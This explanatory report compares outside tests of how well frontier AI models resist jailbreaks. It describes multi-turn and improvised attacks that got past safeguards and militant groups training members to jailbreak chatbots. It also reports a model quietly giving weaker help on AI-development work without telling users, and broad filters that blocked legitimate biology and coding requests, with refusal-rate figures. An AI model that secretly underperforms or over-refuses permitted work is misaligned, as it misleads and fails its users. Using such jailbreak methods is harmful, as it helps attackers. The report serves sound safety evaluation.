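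Experience with earlier models suggests that stronger safeguards slow attacks but do not rule them out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, for certain kinds of harmful request, the expert effort needed to get past safeguards rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

### The cost to legitimate users

Strict filters also block people with good reasons to ask, which FAR.AI's test did not measure. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

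At launch, Anthropic reported that the new safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Someone writing marketing copy might never be blocked, while a biology student could be blocked on almost every question. The safeguards also affected programmers, especially after Anthropic added its extra cyber classifier in July.

Anthropic loosened the biology filter on August 7, about three weeks after FAR.AI's test. It rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Users could then get help with everyday health questions, lab results and coursework, but Fable 5 still did not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design. Anthropic plans to serve professional researchers through programmes that check who they are.

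Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research with both good and bad uses. FAR.AI's July result can't confirm this because FAR.AI tested the older, much broader filter. Anthropic also says a later version of the model, Fable 5.1, blocks the same kinds of risky cybersecurity requests but allows some searching for software vulnerabilities.

At first, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weaker help with some work on building frontier AI models, without telling the user. Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what it was asked or tell the user that it wouldn't. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. Two days after launch, it replaced the restriction with the visible switch to an Opus model that it already used for other blocked subjects.

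OpenAI also chose to be cautious at first. It says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and that this can interfere with harmless work. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model, and security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. OpenAI has promised to reduce the effect on ordinary users, but it kept the same set of safeguards when it updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Update*.

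The GPT-5.6 model itself has become less likely to refuse harmless biology requests. This table shows OpenAI's results for the model's answers without the monitors.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology requests refused | 30.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.7% |

The model became much more useful for ordinary biology and slightly less safe on the most dangerous requests. That may be a reasonable trade with good monitors, which can catch some of the extra unsafe answers. The table leaves out harmless requests that the monitors block, so the true rate of unnecessary refusals is probably higher than 1.1%.

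Filters as broad as Fable 5's at launch were probably not necessary to pass FAR.AI's test. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic let answer the biology questions that it blocked for Fable 5, also had no universal jailbreaks. Neither did GPT-5.5 or, in chemistry, the lightly filtered GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic blocked so much of biology because it was worried about legitimate-looking research that a capable model could turn towards new weapons. FAR.AI deliberately left most such ambiguous requests out of its test.

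## What other tests of these models and their successors found

Other testers mostly agree with FAR.AI about Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, but not about every model. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a company that sells security products, came closest to FAR.AI's results. In August 2026 it ranked 31 models and put Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last.

### F5 Labs' security index

F5 Labs publishes a monthly Comprehensive AI Security Index, which gives higher scores to models that better resist common jailbreaks and prompt injections. These attacks try to make a model produce harmful output or break the rules set for it. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in something the model reads, such as a web page. In August, Claude Fable 5 scored 98.01 and Grok 4.5 scored 45.20.

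Like FAR.AI, F5 Labs tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had added the extra cyber classifier. F5 Labs also measured general capability, and Fable 5 came first there too, at 59.90%. Grok 4.5 scored 53.80%, the highest of any model from its developer. Low capability therefore doesn't explain Fable 5's security score, and Grok 4.5 is capable enough for its weak safeguards to matter.

The older Grok 4.3 scored 70.28 in the same month, 25 points above Grok 4.5. FAR.AI had also found that Grok 4.5 was no better protected than Grok 4.3 outside biology, though it did not find as large a decline.

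These results are less useful for judging the other two models in FAR.AI's comparison. In August, F5 Labs added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, and it added only smaller Flash models from Google.

### How stable the F5 scores are

Grok 4.3's score of 70.28 looks odd because the same model scored 16.25 a month earlier in F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), the July edition of the index. The scores of the three other models that F5 Labs scored in both months also rose.

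| Model | July | August | Share of the gap to 100 that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 97.62 | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.54 | 97.40 | 65% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.58 | 74.65 | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 70.28 | 65% |

F5 Labs probably changed its attacks or its scoring between the two months, though its August post does not mention a change. It had added a new attack to the test in July. A developer can improve the filters around a model it hosts, which might explain one large rise but is unlikely to explain four at once, especially when three of the models closed almost the same share of their gap. GLM-5.2 is also downloadable, and its weights don't change after release.

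Large score changes are not unusual. In the May 2026 edition of the index, F5 Labs reported that three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had fallen 11 to 18 points since the previous edition and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano had fallen 17.

The order of the models seems steadier than their scores, since the four in the table kept the same order in both months. Comparing models within one month is therefore reasonable, but comparing a July score with an August one would be a mistake. Grok 4.5's last place in August is better evidence than its score of 45.20. That score is much higher than Grok 4.3's 16.25 in July, but when F5 Labs tested both models in the same month, Grok 4.5 did worse.

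F5 Labs and FAR.AI got different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It entered the F5 index in May at 65.35, well down the ranking, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it. One possible reason is that OpenAI's strongest filters cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which are three of FAR.AI's five domains. The F5 index covers harmful output more generally, so many of its requests may not trigger those filters. In July, a downloadable Nvidia model scored 83.68 on the F5 index, ahead of the current flagships from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

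### Newer Grok and Gemini models

FAR.AI promised to add models to its leaderboard as developers released them, but on November 11, 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still described only the original four. Organisations rarely rewrite launch posts, so this is weak evidence about whether the ranking has changed, but it means the best evidence on newer models comes from other testers.

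Grok seems to have improved a great deal. In late November, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked Grok 4.7 High third with 93.31, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 92.30. An easier test probably doesn't explain the improvement, because Claude Sonnet 5 rose only from 97.62 in August to 98.00 in November. That closed about a sixth of its gap to 100, compared with two-thirds between July and August.

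Another possible explanation is that F5 Labs ran the newer Grok at a high reasoning level, as the word "High" in the name suggests. When Cisco turned on the reasoning mode of an earlier model, Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell by 45 percentage points. A customer who uses Grok 4.7 at a lower setting may therefore get weaker protection. F5 Labs doesn't test the five weapons and cyber domains separately, so we can't tell from its score whether SpaceXAI has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in chemistry, explosives and nuclear material.

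No Gemini model was in the November top ten, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had the lowest score, 89.15. Google's newer models could score below 89.15 and still be much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more specific evidence on Gemini. Gray Swan, a security company, sends models single-message and multi-message jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. It has tested 54 models this way and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. The table gives the results it reported in November 2026 for three models. The last column shows how many attempts an attacker would need for an even chance of at least one success, if attempts were independent.

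| Model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts for an even chance (chemical / biological) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 50 / 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30 / 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 12 / 11 |

Google's newer model was still easier to break than OpenAI's. Gemini 4 Neon's rate was about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's in chemistry and twice as high in biology. The rates are all low, however, and differ only in degree, whereas in July FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Google's model and none for OpenAI's.

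Real attempts are not independent. Some requests are probably much harder to get answered than others, and an attacker who repeats a failed approach may keep failing. A skilled attacker who learns from each refusal would need fewer attempts than the table shows.

All three models did slightly worse in biology than in chemistry, the reverse of FAR.AI's result for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google may have improved its chemistry safeguards since July. But FAR.AI and Gray Swan each wrote their own requests, and Gray Swan's biology requests may be easier to get past a filter than its chemistry ones.

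Gray Swan collects its attacks through public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models for prize money. Its competition from November 16 to 27, 2026 drew 4,508 people, who made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants (1,179) broke any model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding.

These participants could change their approach after seeing a model's answer, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were fixed. The participants' results support FAR.AI's warning that a model may still be breakable even if FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. They also suggest that breaking a well-protected model takes either skill or a lot of patience.

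### Counting wrongly refused requests

The Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, penalises models for refusing harmless requests, unlike the F5, Gray Swan and FAR.AI figures above. It covers 56 models and combines five evaluations. Four come from public sources, and Artificial Analysis built the fifth to test whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

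For each type of harm, Artificial Analysis sends harmful requests along with harmless ones on the same subject. It then works out two percentages:

- the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses
- the compliance rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it answers

The index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. If it were an arithmetic mean with two-thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused everything would score 67, and one that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90.

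Such a test could help show how much of Fable 5's strength came from refusing too much. It would not settle the question, because Artificial Analysis deliberately started with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and left out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement. Fable 5's early filters caused the most trouble for legitimate researchers, whose requests are more ambiguous.

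The index also covers a different range of subjects, including self-harm and child safety as well as offensive cyber and the chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive domains. A model could gain or lose several places because of subjects that FAR.AI did not test. Like FAR.AI, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' own services, with the filters in place.

### The US government's covert tests

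In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, which GAO had identified as the four most used AI platforms in April. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four gave information that GAO considered good enough to help someone plan and carry out an attack. This seems at first to contradict FAR.AI's result.

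GAO used two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labeled them A to D in its results so that readers can't identify them. Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce a plan. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques. GAO adds on its summary page that the information was not new. The platforms assembled it into a workable plan in hours, which might have taken a person weeks or months.

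The investigators' method probably explains much of why their results differed from FAR.AI's. The commentator Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that they began with prompts written in advance, drawn from a US standards agency, a research organisation and academic studies. Those prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised follow-up messages based on each platform's answers, and these worked. FAR.AI calls the first kind of attack static and the second dynamic, and it tried only static attacks.

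Cisco, which sells security products, compared attacks made in a single exchange with attacks spread over several messages on some earlier models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, single-exchange attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time and longer ones 11.16%. Against GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models in the study, although some models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations.

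GAO's test was also much easier for a model to fail, since a few bad answers were enough. GAO needed one usable plan from each platform, while FAR.AI required the same attack to work on most of a domain's 72 requests. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the GAO exercise and found that three, or just under 1%, fell short of its current policy, so a test that averaged over responses would have given ChatGPT an excellent score for the same conversations.

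The FAR.AI and GAO tests covered only some of the same subjects. FAR.AI tested explosives but had no category for physical attacks on the grid. Much of what GAO obtained was about targets, places and timing, which a filter for technical weapons knowledge might miss.

However, Claude and ChatGPT were probably not both given the grid scenario. Two of the four platforms got the bomb scenario, and only one of the six possible pairs excludes both Claude and ChatGPT. If the assignment was fully random, there was a five in six chance that at least one of them gave GAO information about explosives, a domain in which FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for either company's models.

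GAO also tested earlier models from at least three of the companies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the public launch of GPT-5.6 to July 9 and lists Grok 4.5 among that month's releases. The age difference may not explain much, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the older models in FAR.AI's test, had no universal jailbreaks either.

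GAO's investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts, starting with free ones and in some cases moving to paid ones. FAR.AI used the API, where a company's safeguards may differ.

These differences make the two results compatible. Claude and ChatGPT may have been well protected against a fixed attack that anyone could reuse, but still have failed against a person who kept talking to them for several hours. GAO's result is the better guide to what a determined amateur could get in spring 2026. It can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO tested each platform on only one scenario and did not publish which platform each letter stood for.

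The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading systems released up to October 2025. Its expert testers similarly found vulnerabilities in every one whose safeguards they tested. The strength of safeguards varied between models, but the institute did not publish a ranking of developers.

### Why the scores can't share a scale

The testers agree most about Claude. Anthropic's models led the F5 index in July, August and November, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of successful single-exchange attacks among the 15 models in Cisco's study. Grok 4.5 did badly with both testers who scored it, FAR.AI and F5 Labs. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both draw on widely known jailbreaks and may have used some of the same ones.

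The tests' results differ most for OpenAI's models, especially GPT-5.4. It was the fourth most secure model in the November F5 index, with a score of 93.21. In September it was the most vulnerable model in 0DIN's *LLM Rankings*, which tests models against exploits that researchers have validated. Of 1,385 attempts against it, 492 succeeded (36%), a slightly higher rate than for Grok 4.20 (34%). Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the best models in the F5 index, was fifth on 0DIN's list, with 14% of attempts succeeding.

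A reader can't resolve this by converting one score into another, because the testers measure different things.

| Tester | Kind of attack | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Fixed in advance | Number of universal jailbreaks found |
| F5 Labs | Common jailbreaks and prompt injections | Security score, higher is better |
| Gray Swan | Jailbreaks of one or several messages | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
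| Artificial Analysis | Harmful requests, some with adversarial techniques, and harmless ones | Weighted mean of correct refusals and correct answers |
| GAO | Improvised by a person | Whether the platform gave a usable plan |

Even with identical attacks and requests, the measures could give different results. Suppose two models are each tested with 100 attacks. On model A, ten attacks always work and the other 90 never do. On model B, every attack works on a random 10% of requests. The average success rate is 10% for both models, but by FAR.AI's measure, A has ten universal jailbreaks and B has none. Someone who keeps trying to get one answer will succeed with either model, after about ten attempts on average.

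The best measure depends on the attacker. A would be far more useful to someone with hundreds of questions, but B is about as dangerous as A when the attacker needs a single missing fact.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a framework for grading each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The framework resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. With a shared scale, a company and an outside tester could agree on how serious a jailbreak is. Their rankings of whole models would still differ, because each tester would still choose its own attacks.

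## What the developers said, and whether Google's objection holds

Two of the four developers commented on the results when FAR.AI released them on July 29, 2026, according to a WIRED article by Will Knight that day. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Anthropic credited sustained investment for its result. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not reply.

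Anthropic's explanation is flattering to the company but plausible, since FAR.AI's researchers also attributed the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences. OpenAI could have made the same claim, but at some risk, because five days later Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave wrote that a recent universal jailbreak had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. They did not say whether the jailbreak would have met FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

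Among those who responded, only Shah disputed what the results mean. If many of the 249 universal jailbreaks found for Gemini 3.1 Pro produced little that would help an attacker, the count would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

### Google and SpaceXAI after the test

As of early December 2026, neither Google nor SpaceXAI appears to have announced a fix or policy change in response to the test. They may have made fixes without announcing them, since both had the full details before publication.

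The developers' newer models have done fairly well in tests by other groups, Grok 4.7 with F5 Labs and Gemini 4 Neon with Gray Swan. Neither group used FAR.AI's set of attacks, so these results don't show whether the July jailbreaks still work.

The companies' reporting channels give a better idea of how they treat jailbreaks in general. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google and SpaceXAI both exclude jailbreaks from the programmes researchers use to report security flaws. Google says this is because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on the feedback tools in its products instead.

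The two authors tried those tools. One is a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, and Google does not acknowledge these reports. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, where Google warns that it may not act on a report. Neither lets a researcher explain the method behind a jailbreak.

SpaceXAI asks researchers to send an email. Barton-Cooper did so in October 2025, attaching screenshots of answers obtained with a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

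Both authors have a stake in this argument, since Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper sent the report that SpaceXAI did not follow up. But readers can check the exclusions in the companies' own programme rules.

Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks conflicts with FAR.AI's view that the weaknesses are fixable now. FAR.AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that defences already exist for every weakness it found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But Gleave has estimated that safeguards need about a year of testing and repair before release. Most companies would call that a long-term effort, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Slow repair is still a poor reason to turn reports away, because the engineers doing the work need to know which jailbreaks succeed.

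Companies may also stay silent because they fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of its model's dangers could help someone sue it for negligence. Such fear might explain some of SpaceXAI's silence, but there is no direct evidence for it, and OpenAI was just as silent about a result in its favour.

### What a count of jailbreaks leaves out

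FAR.AI agrees with Shah that its test was not comprehensive. That alone doesn't support his objection, because more attacks could only have added to Gemini's total. The objection therefore depends on severity.

To assess severity for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind looks for scenarios in which the model could give attackers "meaningful uplift" that leads to additional harm on a severe scale, according to its safety report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. Uplift means help beyond what someone could get without the model. An answer that sounds dangerous but is available in a library would provide very little uplift.

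Timm and colleagues acknowledge that FAR.AI did not measure uplift or directly check whether the answers were accurate. They plan to assess the models' capabilities more in future versions of the leaderboard.

The requests also vary in severity. The chemical domain, for example, covers both chemical warfare agents and the hazards of volatile organic compounds, a group that includes many common solvents. FAR.AI aimed for technical requests that were clearly harmful and realistic, not the worst it could think of. It reasoned that extreme requests may be easier for safeguards to recognise, and that attackers could also use help with less spectacular problems. This approach makes sense in a test of safeguards.

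Every request counts equally towards the 75% threshold. A domain's 36 technical requests cover six subjects, six on each. An attack can fail 18 of the domain's 72 requests and still qualify as a universal jailbreak, so it could fail every technical request on three of the six subjects. A universal jailbreak in chemistry could in principle get no technical help with chemical warfare agents. FAR.AI published its results by domain, not by subject, so readers can't tell whether any of the July jailbreaks had a gap like this.

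The test rules out the most dismissive version of Shah's objection, that the jailbreaks were trivial. Outside experts had reviewed the technical requests for harm, the graders required specific and relevant answers, and an attack was very unlikely to succeed on 54 requests by luck.

The instructions for the people who checked the graders show what counted as specific. A reply that opened with a refusal but then gave a usable procedure was a success, while a general, textbook-style outline was a failure. For technical requests, the reply had to contain enough detail for an expert to assess its accuracy, but FAR.AI did not ask an expert to do so.

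After Claude Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to harmless. The list is an independent guide to how serious FAR.AI's six cyber subjects were, and all six seem to belong in the two most serious categories.

| Anthropic's category | FAR.AI's cyber subjects |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Malware, denial of service, data exfiltration |
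| High-risk, with legitimate uses | Credential compromise, network intrusion, privilege escalation |

Anthropic, one of Google's competitors, intends to block both categories in Fable 5. Google may set different limits, but a company wouldn't have to be unusually cautious to refuse these requests.

### Whether jailbroken models give worse answers

Shah's objection would be stronger if jailbreaking made models less accurate, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax. An attacker might then get a long, detailed answer that didn't work.

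How much a jailbreak reduces a model's accuracy is hard to measure on real weapons questions, because checking the answers requires rare expertise and may be dangerous. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Kristina Nikolić, Florian Tramèr and colleagues, used harmless questions instead. The researchers trained models to refuse mathematics, used jailbreaks to make them answer anyway, and checked the answers. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that accuracy fell by as much as 92%. If that is a proportion of the original accuracy, a model that had solved 90 of 100 problems would solve only about seven after the worst jailbreak.

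That was the worst case, and it involved models from early 2025 or earlier. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), however, Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found almost no jailbreak tax in some recent proprietary models. Gleave said the difference may arise because the tax varies from model to model or, more likely in his view, because sufficiently capable models can overcome most of it. Timm and colleagues accept the second explanation and conclude that developers can't rely on the tax for safety.

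This makes a large tax on Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 less likely but doesn't rule one out. Gleave did not say whether Zhu's team had tested either model, and the tax may depend on the jailbreak as well as the model. FAR.AI's attacks combine several techniques, and those that disguise the text could make a question harder for the model to understand.

FAR.AI's graders would have caught some of the damage, since they would have failed answers that had lost detail or gone off topic. But they might have passed an answer with all the right headings and the wrong numbers.

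Such errors matter most in a long project. Suppose an attacker needs ten correct answers in a row and can't check any of them, and each answer has the same chance of being correct, independent of the others.

| Accuracy of each answer | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 81% (a tenth lower) | 12% |
| 45% (half as high) | About 1 in 3,000 |

Even a small loss of accuracy could therefore protect the public against a complicated weapon. It would protect much less against cyberattacks, because an attacker can run the code, see the error and ask again. So even if jailbreaking does make Gemini less accurate, Google's argument would be stronger for chemistry than for cyber.

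Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that some of the answers FAR.AI obtained looked "pretty capable". He could not say whether a version trained only to be helpful would have given better answers, because FAR.AI had no such version of most of the models. He thought developers should make that comparison, since they have the necessary access.

Google is well placed to test this because it has the unredacted report. It could ask the model harmless chemistry questions with known answers, with and without the same jailbreaks, and compare its accuracy. It could also ask its own weapons experts to judge the harmful answers. Google does not appear to have published results from any such test on the July jailbreaks, so Shah's objection raises doubt but does not show that the jailbreaks were mild.

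Timm and colleagues argue that a jailbreak tax would not change the overall comparison, because the models differed so much in the number of jailbreaks found. This is convincing for the gap between Gemini and the two models with no jailbreaks, but less so for the gap between Gemini and Grok. If jailbreaks left one of those two much less accurate than the other, which of them is more dangerous in practice could change.

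### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

The Frontier Model Forum proposed a framework in November 2026 that could help settle disputes like this one. Ferreira reports that it grades each jailbreak by capability gained, breadth and ease of use.

These criteria closely resemble those in the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, an earlier Anthropic draft that scores a jailbreak on four measures. Anthropic released the draft with its list of cyber requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Google, Amazon and Microsoft worked on the scale with Anthropic.

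| Measure | What it covers | When the score is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts, and could do severe harm |
| Breadth | How many different tasks the same jailbreak works on | It works on many kinds of target and attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | The model does most of the work |
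| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but cannot lower it.

Capability gain matters more than the other measures. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad and easy to use it is. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain score, because an attacker who needs expert knowledge to pick out the good answers is still doing the hardest part.

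Capability gain also depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would get level 0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

### How the July jailbreaks would score

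On three of the four measures, the July jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok look fairly serious. Anthropic wrote its scale for cyber, so it applies only approximately to the other domains.

| Measure | Evidence from FAR.AI's test | Probable score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Specific, relevant answers, with no check of accuracy or uplift | Unknown |
| Breadth | At least 54 of a domain's 72 requests, and some attacks worked in several domains | High |
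| Ease of weaponisation | Fixed attacks that can be reused with new questions | High in cyber, unclear elsewhere |
| Discoverability | Many components are public, but FAR.AI withheld the finished attacks | Medium to high |

What counts as easy is unclear outside cyber, because a model can write malicious code but can't buy chemicals or work in a laboratory. A chemistry jailbreak may be simple to use and still leave the attacker with most of the work to do.

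The discoverability score depends on whether one rates the finished attack or the techniques combined in it. Anthropic gives a zero to a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret, and each of FAR.AI's finished attacks fits that description. But working combinations were common enough that an attacker with the same list of techniques wouldn't need FAR.AI's finished attacks. An attacker without the list would first have to assemble one, mostly from public sources.

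The remaining issue is capability gain, and FAR.AI's grading provides little evidence about it. Its lists of expected harmful details came from a jailbroken DeepSeek model, so a Gemini reply could pass by giving half of what a free model had already provided. Gemini's answers may have been more accurate or complete than DeepSeek's, but a pass doesn't show that.

Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. He argued that a jailbroken answer from a proprietary model could still provide uplift if it was better than what those easier-to-break models give. This is a reasonable standard, but FAR.AI did not test whether answers from Gemini or Grok met it.

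However, a capability gain does not require secret knowledge. In the US government's covert tests, which Brinsa describes, investigators judged the chatbots' information good enough for planning an attack, even though it was not new. By that standard, a model that put ordinary information together well could provide a serious gain.

Shah is therefore right that FAR.AI's count doesn't measure severity, which could decide the grade on Anthropic's scale. But his objection doesn't undermine the finding that Gemini's safeguards failed against common attacks that two competitors withstood. Google trains the model to refuse these requests, and without a jailbreak it nearly always did. A successful jailbreak shows that the safeguards failed, even if the answer is of limited use.

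Grading by severity could also make the models with no universal jailbreaks look worse. Under Anthropic's draft, a reviewer can raise the severity level of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if even one of its outputs is dangerous enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. FAR.AI would not have counted such a jailbreak.

Measuring each jailbreak against what is already available could also let every company call its own problem minor. If an attacker can get the same answer from several poorly protected models, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it pointed out that other models could reproduce the demonstration that led to Fable 5's withdrawal. The argument may be correct for each model, but it gives no company a reason to fix its safeguards first.

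A shared scale also wouldn't settle who does the grading. Developers mostly grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. Google has the same incentive when it questions the severity of FAR.AI's findings, though that doesn't make Shah wrong.

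They propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to grade all reports by one set of rules, much as the CERT Coordination Center has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Such an organisation could have graded the July jailbreaks from the unredacted report, so the public would not have had to trust either FAR.AI's count or Google's view of it.

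## What observers concluded, and the argument about the weakest model

FAR.AI concluded that strong safeguards on some models do limited good while other models are easy to break. An attacker blocked by one model can try another, so the public's protection depends largely on the weakest capable model available. Several outside experts broadly agree. But FAR.AI may have left the weakest capable models out of its ranking, which makes it harder to say how much fixing Grok's and Gemini's safeguards would help.

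### How the argument works

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI describes misuse as a race. An attacker who meets a refusal will probably try several models. The attacker may give up, or make enough noise for security staff to notice, or find a model that breaks. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A safeguard makes it harder to misuse the model it protects, and no other.
2. Attackers can choose among models, and will tend to pick the cheapest one that is good enough for the task.
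3. The cost of misuse is therefore the lowest cost among all the models that are good enough.
4. Strengthening any model except the weakest leaves that cost unchanged.

FAR.AI's headline costs for breaking the safeguards were $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for the other two models. If these were the only models available and all were equally capable, misuse would cost $58. If SpaceXAI had matched Anthropic's safeguards, the cost would have risen only to $278, because attackers would have moved to Gemini. Raising it to more than $14,200 would have required both SpaceXAI and Google to improve their safeguards. The $14,200 figure is shaky, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

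The argument assumes that attackers switch models, that the models are similarly capable, and that nobody catches attackers while they are still failing. None of these assumptions is completely true, and the second is the biggest problem for the argument.

### Whether attackers switch models

The best evidence on switching comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, and published her study in July 2026. The interviewees said the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both main factions had set up specialist AI units, which managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Contacts linked to Islamic State trained selected commanders to write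 prompts and jailbreak the models.

ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the teams at five to 20 people. It adds that operatives combined different tools, so when one model refused, they could probably manipulate another into answering.

There is better evidence of users switching accounts than of users switching models. HSToday's longer summary describes users who worked around restrictions, asked their trainers for help, or moved to a new account when a platform blocked the old one. It doesn't mention anyone moving to another model after a refusal. Still, a group that already pays for several services can switch between them at almost no extra cost.

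Most of the AI use in the study dates from 2024, and Juelich did not test whether the same methods would work on current safeguards. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well Claude Fable 5 or Grok 4.5 would have resisted them. It is better evidence of how attackers behave, and better safeguards on some models would give them more reason to switch to others.

Juelich reached the same conclusion as FAR.AI. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," she said in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). She argued that one provider's strong safeguards don't make society safer if other companies don't care about safety.

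That is slightly overstated, because some attackers won't switch. Suppose half start with a well-protected model, and 80% of those move to a weak one after a refusal. Then 90% of all attackers end up with a weak model, and the strong safeguards stop the other 10%. That is a modest benefit, but an impulsive person with one account and no trainers may be much less likely to switch than an organised group.

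### Whether anyone notices the failed attempts

Trying several models carries some risk, because every refused request can leave a record with the company that received it. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement.

But one company may not know what another has recorded. Someone Anthropic bans could open an account with SpaceXAI the same day. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, said the important information about terrorists' use of AI is scattered among companies, intelligence agencies and researchers. She has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives would share it.

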